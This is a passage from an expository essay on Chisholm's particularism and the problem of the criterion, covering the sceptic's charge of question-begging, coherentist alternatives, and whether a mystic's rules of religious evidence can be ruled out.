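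This answer creates a difficulty for Chisholm's initial claim that the owner's belief about the clock is justified only if the conditionals behind it are justified. If cases like hers justify the rules, it is circular to say that the rules also justify her belief. But in the lecture Chisholm says that nobody has to apply a criterion to know that this is a hand, and he quotes Spinoza's remark that we can know without knowing that we know. He would do better to weaken the 1964 claim so that the conditionals only have to be true, not justified. The palm reader would still have no justification, because no true rule connects lines on palms with an early death.

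### The sceptic and the enthusiast

Chisholm admits that particularism begs the question against the sceptic, but he thinks that every response does and that few philosophers have had the courage to recognise this. He denies that the sceptic is therefore right, because scepticism is only one of three possibilities and has no more to recommend it than the others. He adds that his own approach has in its favour "the fact that we do know many things, after all".

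The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* objects that this last remark only restates what particularists assume. On this objection, particularists have no reason of their own for the list of cases they start from, in addition to being unable to persuade a sceptic. Robert Amico made a similar criticism in 1988, and Chisholm replied that he had not been trying to solve the problem, because it "has no solution". He preferred particularism because it allows philosophers to make progress in explaining knowledge.

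Chisholm is right that the sceptic also begs the question if the sceptic asserts that we can't answer either question, A or B, without first answering the other. His charge is less convincing against a sceptic who only asks which to answer first and suspends judgement when he gets no good reply, because that sceptic hasn't assumed anything he needs to defend.

Some later philosophers start with both particular cases and rules. Michael DePaul describes a coherentist who adjusts beliefs about each to fit the other until they agree. Chisholm did much the same with the sheep, except that he was much readier to give up a rule than a case. But this method does not satisfy the sceptic either, since it assumes that some of our initial beliefs are worth keeping.

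Chisholm had seen a different problem in 1964. He noted that some philosophers treat moral or religious experience as a source of knowledge about right and wrong or about God, much as we treat apparent memories and perceptions as sources of knowledge. He added that, "unfortunately", other "enthusiasts" (an old word for people who claim private revelations) claim the same status for still other subjects. A mystic could propose the rule that if a person believes, without ground for doubt, that God is speaking to him, then it is evident to him that God is speaking to him. If asked what justifies this rule, the mystic could say that he fitted it to cases, just as Chisholm did, and that he does know many things about God.

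Chisholm could reply that mystics contradict one another, and that a mystic who knows this has a ground for doubt. People who look at the same mantelpiece mostly agree without consulting one another, and the example of the witnesses shows how strongly such agreement can support a belief. Sight and revelation differ in this respect, although we have to use our eyes and ears to discover the difference. But this reply does not work against a mystic who has only met people whose revelations match his own. Chisholm holds that rules of evidence are objectively true or false, so he can say that the mystic's rule is false. To argue for this, he would have to rely on his own judgement about which cases are knowledge, and he does not include the mystic's revelations.
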